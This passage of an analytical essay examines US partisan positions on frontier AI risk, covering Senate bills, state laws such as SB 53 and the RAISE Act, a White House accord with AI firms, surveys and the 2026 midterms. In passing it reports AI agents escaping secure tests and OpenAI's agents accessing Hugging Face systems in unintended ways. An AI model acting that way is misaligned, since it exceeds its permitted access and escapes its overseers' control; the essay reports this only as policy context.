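Part of the Senate measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. The clause that senators voted 99–1 to remove in 2025 would have put no federal safety rules in place of the state laws, so a senator could consistently oppose that clause and support replacing state rules with a national standard.

Thune spoke in favour of legislation on 14 September, the day Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes him on rules for frontier models: "Guardrails there make sense to me". He also told reporters that Congress could guard against the more consequential threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead. Trump said the same day that existing powers were enough, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules.

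*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. In October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that it called for federal standards to cover risks including loss of human control and agents escaping secure tests. The framework also proposed an emergency line to China modelled on the Soviet-era "red phone".

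Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, had gone further than Thune a year earlier. In September 2025, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers that explicitly include loss of control. A developer that released a system without taking part could be fined at least $1 million a day. Hawley has other objections to AI, and has sponsored bills to keep companion chatbots away from children and to make companies report jobs lost to AI. But the 2025 bill is hard to explain as a Democratic election scare, since a Republican co-introduced it more than a year before the midterms. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* on 15 September 2026 that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote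 on their AI bill.

Bernie Sanders's proposal is much more drastic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the ban would be permanent, while a pause on other advanced development would last until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies that violated either would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The investor whose warning RedState repeated was right about the maximum sentence.

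Sanders and his co-sponsor, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar, also define superintelligence broadly. WLRN reports that their summary includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, whereas researchers usually use the word only for systems that far exceed it. Someone could fear superintelligence in the researchers' sense and still reject a ban that might apply to a system only as capable as a person.

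The Los Angeles Times also describes Sanders and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican and Trump ally, as "strange bedfellows" working on legislation about AI's greatest dangers. The newspaper names no bill they wrote together, and Luna was not a sponsor of the superintelligence ban when Sanders announced it. Their cooperation shows that a Republican close to Trump can work on the issue, though she may not share Sanders's view of the remedy.

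### Republicans who distrust the companies

Some Republican senators have dismissed the warnings by questioning who gains from them. Cruz told Raw Story that much of what he had heard looked like "rent-seeking" (trying to make money by shaping rules), with giant companies asking the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked him for regulation really wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

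Despite his suspicion, Cruz negotiated with Klobuchar. Two months later, he said he hoped the parties could find common ground "on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Budd opposed slowing down because China would not, but wanted the companies to focus their engineers on safety. Scott argued that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. His remark challenges the executives' sincerity, but it is also a reasonable thing to say to anyone who sincerely believes the warnings.

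John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had proposed AI rules himself, complained before the midterms that Democrats were politicising the issue. After the elections, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper gave that complaint some support. He told Senate colleagues that they had a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, and listed AI safety among the three things they should show voters they could deliver. A party that campaigns on AI safety has a reason to deliver it, but may also have a reason not to share the credit with members of the other party, such as Kennedy.

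### Votes in the states

The three best-known state laws on frontier AI came from Democratic-led states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits starting in 2028.

The party split has varied between states. California's Senate, which had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8 in September 2025, which looks like a party-line vote. Three months earlier, New York's Senate had passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1. The chamber had only 41 Democrats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. The New York Assembly passed it by 119 to 22, with at least 16 Republicans in favour.

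The two laws address much the same danger, so if Republican legislators simply did not believe in it, they would probably have voted similarly in both states. The difference could reflect the wording of the bills, local party leaders, or how much California's Republicans dislike regulation of an industry based in their state. In Illinois, Democrats held more than three-fifths of the seats in both chambers, and a Democratic governor signed SB 315. They could pass it without any Republican votes, so its passage is little evidence of what Illinois Republicans believed.

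Democrats have also blocked or weakened such laws. Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in 2024. Before signing the RAISE Act, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, insisted on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Both governors had to consider technology companies as well as their party, and neither said the danger was imaginary.

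### What the administration signed

Trump's administration has supervised frontier AI more closely than his posts suggest. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. In June Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

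In June, the administration also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security, according to Fortune (2026). Officials and several AI companies later reviewed a framework for evaluating models, but the officials refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

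On 29 September, fifteen days after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

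The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text that Trump and the White House posted. The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
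- a committee of independent board members who receive the findings and make sure that problems are fixed

The first commitment covers cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also requires controls to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. Trump signed a document that treats misaligned AI behaviour as a real problem. The document does not mention AI conquering the world, so he could sign it without retracting the word "hoax".

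Trump was more consistent about the remedy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. But the accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. That language is closer to Thune's position than to Trump's claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

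The accord and the FRONTIER Act both rely on internal safeguards and outside auditors. But under the accord, a company answers to its own board and would face no legal penalty for ignoring an auditor. The bill would have the government license the auditors and would let it stop dangerous development. Much of the dispute between the White House and the bill's sponsors is therefore about who enforces the safeguards.

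A politician's signature, like a vote, can be hard to interpret. Trump signed five weeks before the midterms, when polls showed wide support for stricter AI rules. On the same day, he ordered agencies to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* described as an attempt to improve the technology's image. The export controls are better evidence that officials took some of the dangers seriously, because they imposed a real cost on an American company.

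### Local officials

Surveys avoid some of the problems with votes because officials can give their opinions without a party leader tracking their answers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out. It found that Republicans and Democrats had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed on what the government should do.

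The share of Republican officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% in a year, while the Democratic share rose from 75% to 84%. The gap fell from 32 points to 16. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, that 16-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the parties probably moved closer together.

This is some of the best evidence that politicians disagree more about regulation than about risk. But most of the risks in the survey were less extreme than loss of control. Of all respondents, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% threats to American democracy. The officials also answered before Trump returned to office and before AI agents attacked anyone. Members of Congress, who depend more on national donors and on the president's support, might have answered differently even at the time.

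### Campaign money

The main political committees on both sides of the debate over AI regulation were set up to support candidates of both parties. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, has a Democratic affiliate called Think Big and a Republican one called American Mission. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded its rival, Public First.

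Both sides spent more on Democrats than on Republicans. Donors on both sides need votes from whichever party wins, and the Democrats were on their way to winning Congress, so donors may have backed candidates for their usefulness rather than their views on AI risk.

The advertisements complicate matters further because they often had little to do with AI. Think Big attacked Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, over the immigration work of his former employer, the data company Palantir. Voters persuaded by that advertisement would have learned nothing about AI safety, and their votes would not show what they thought about it.

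### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

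That is good evidence that AI had become an important election issue, but much weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe elected Democrats. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it grouped voters angry about electricity bills with those afraid of losing control of AI. It also included people who voted Republican, perhaps because they wanted America to build AI faster. And midterm voters usually punish the president's party, whatever the issues. To find out whether the warnings changed votes, researchers would need to compare similar districts where candidates did and did not campaign on them, or question the same voters before and after the campaign.

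The results do change which bills Congress is likely to consider. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers, a disagreement unrelated to ideology or the danger of AI. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), expects Democrats to struggle, though some sceptical Republicans may help them.

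Even if every Senate Democrat supports a bill, it will need 4 Republican votes to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes the bill and every member votes on the override, it will need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A bill that also covered jobs and data centres would give Republicans many reasons to vote no. A bill limited to loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, perhaps based on the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, would be a much better test of whether the parties disagree about the danger.
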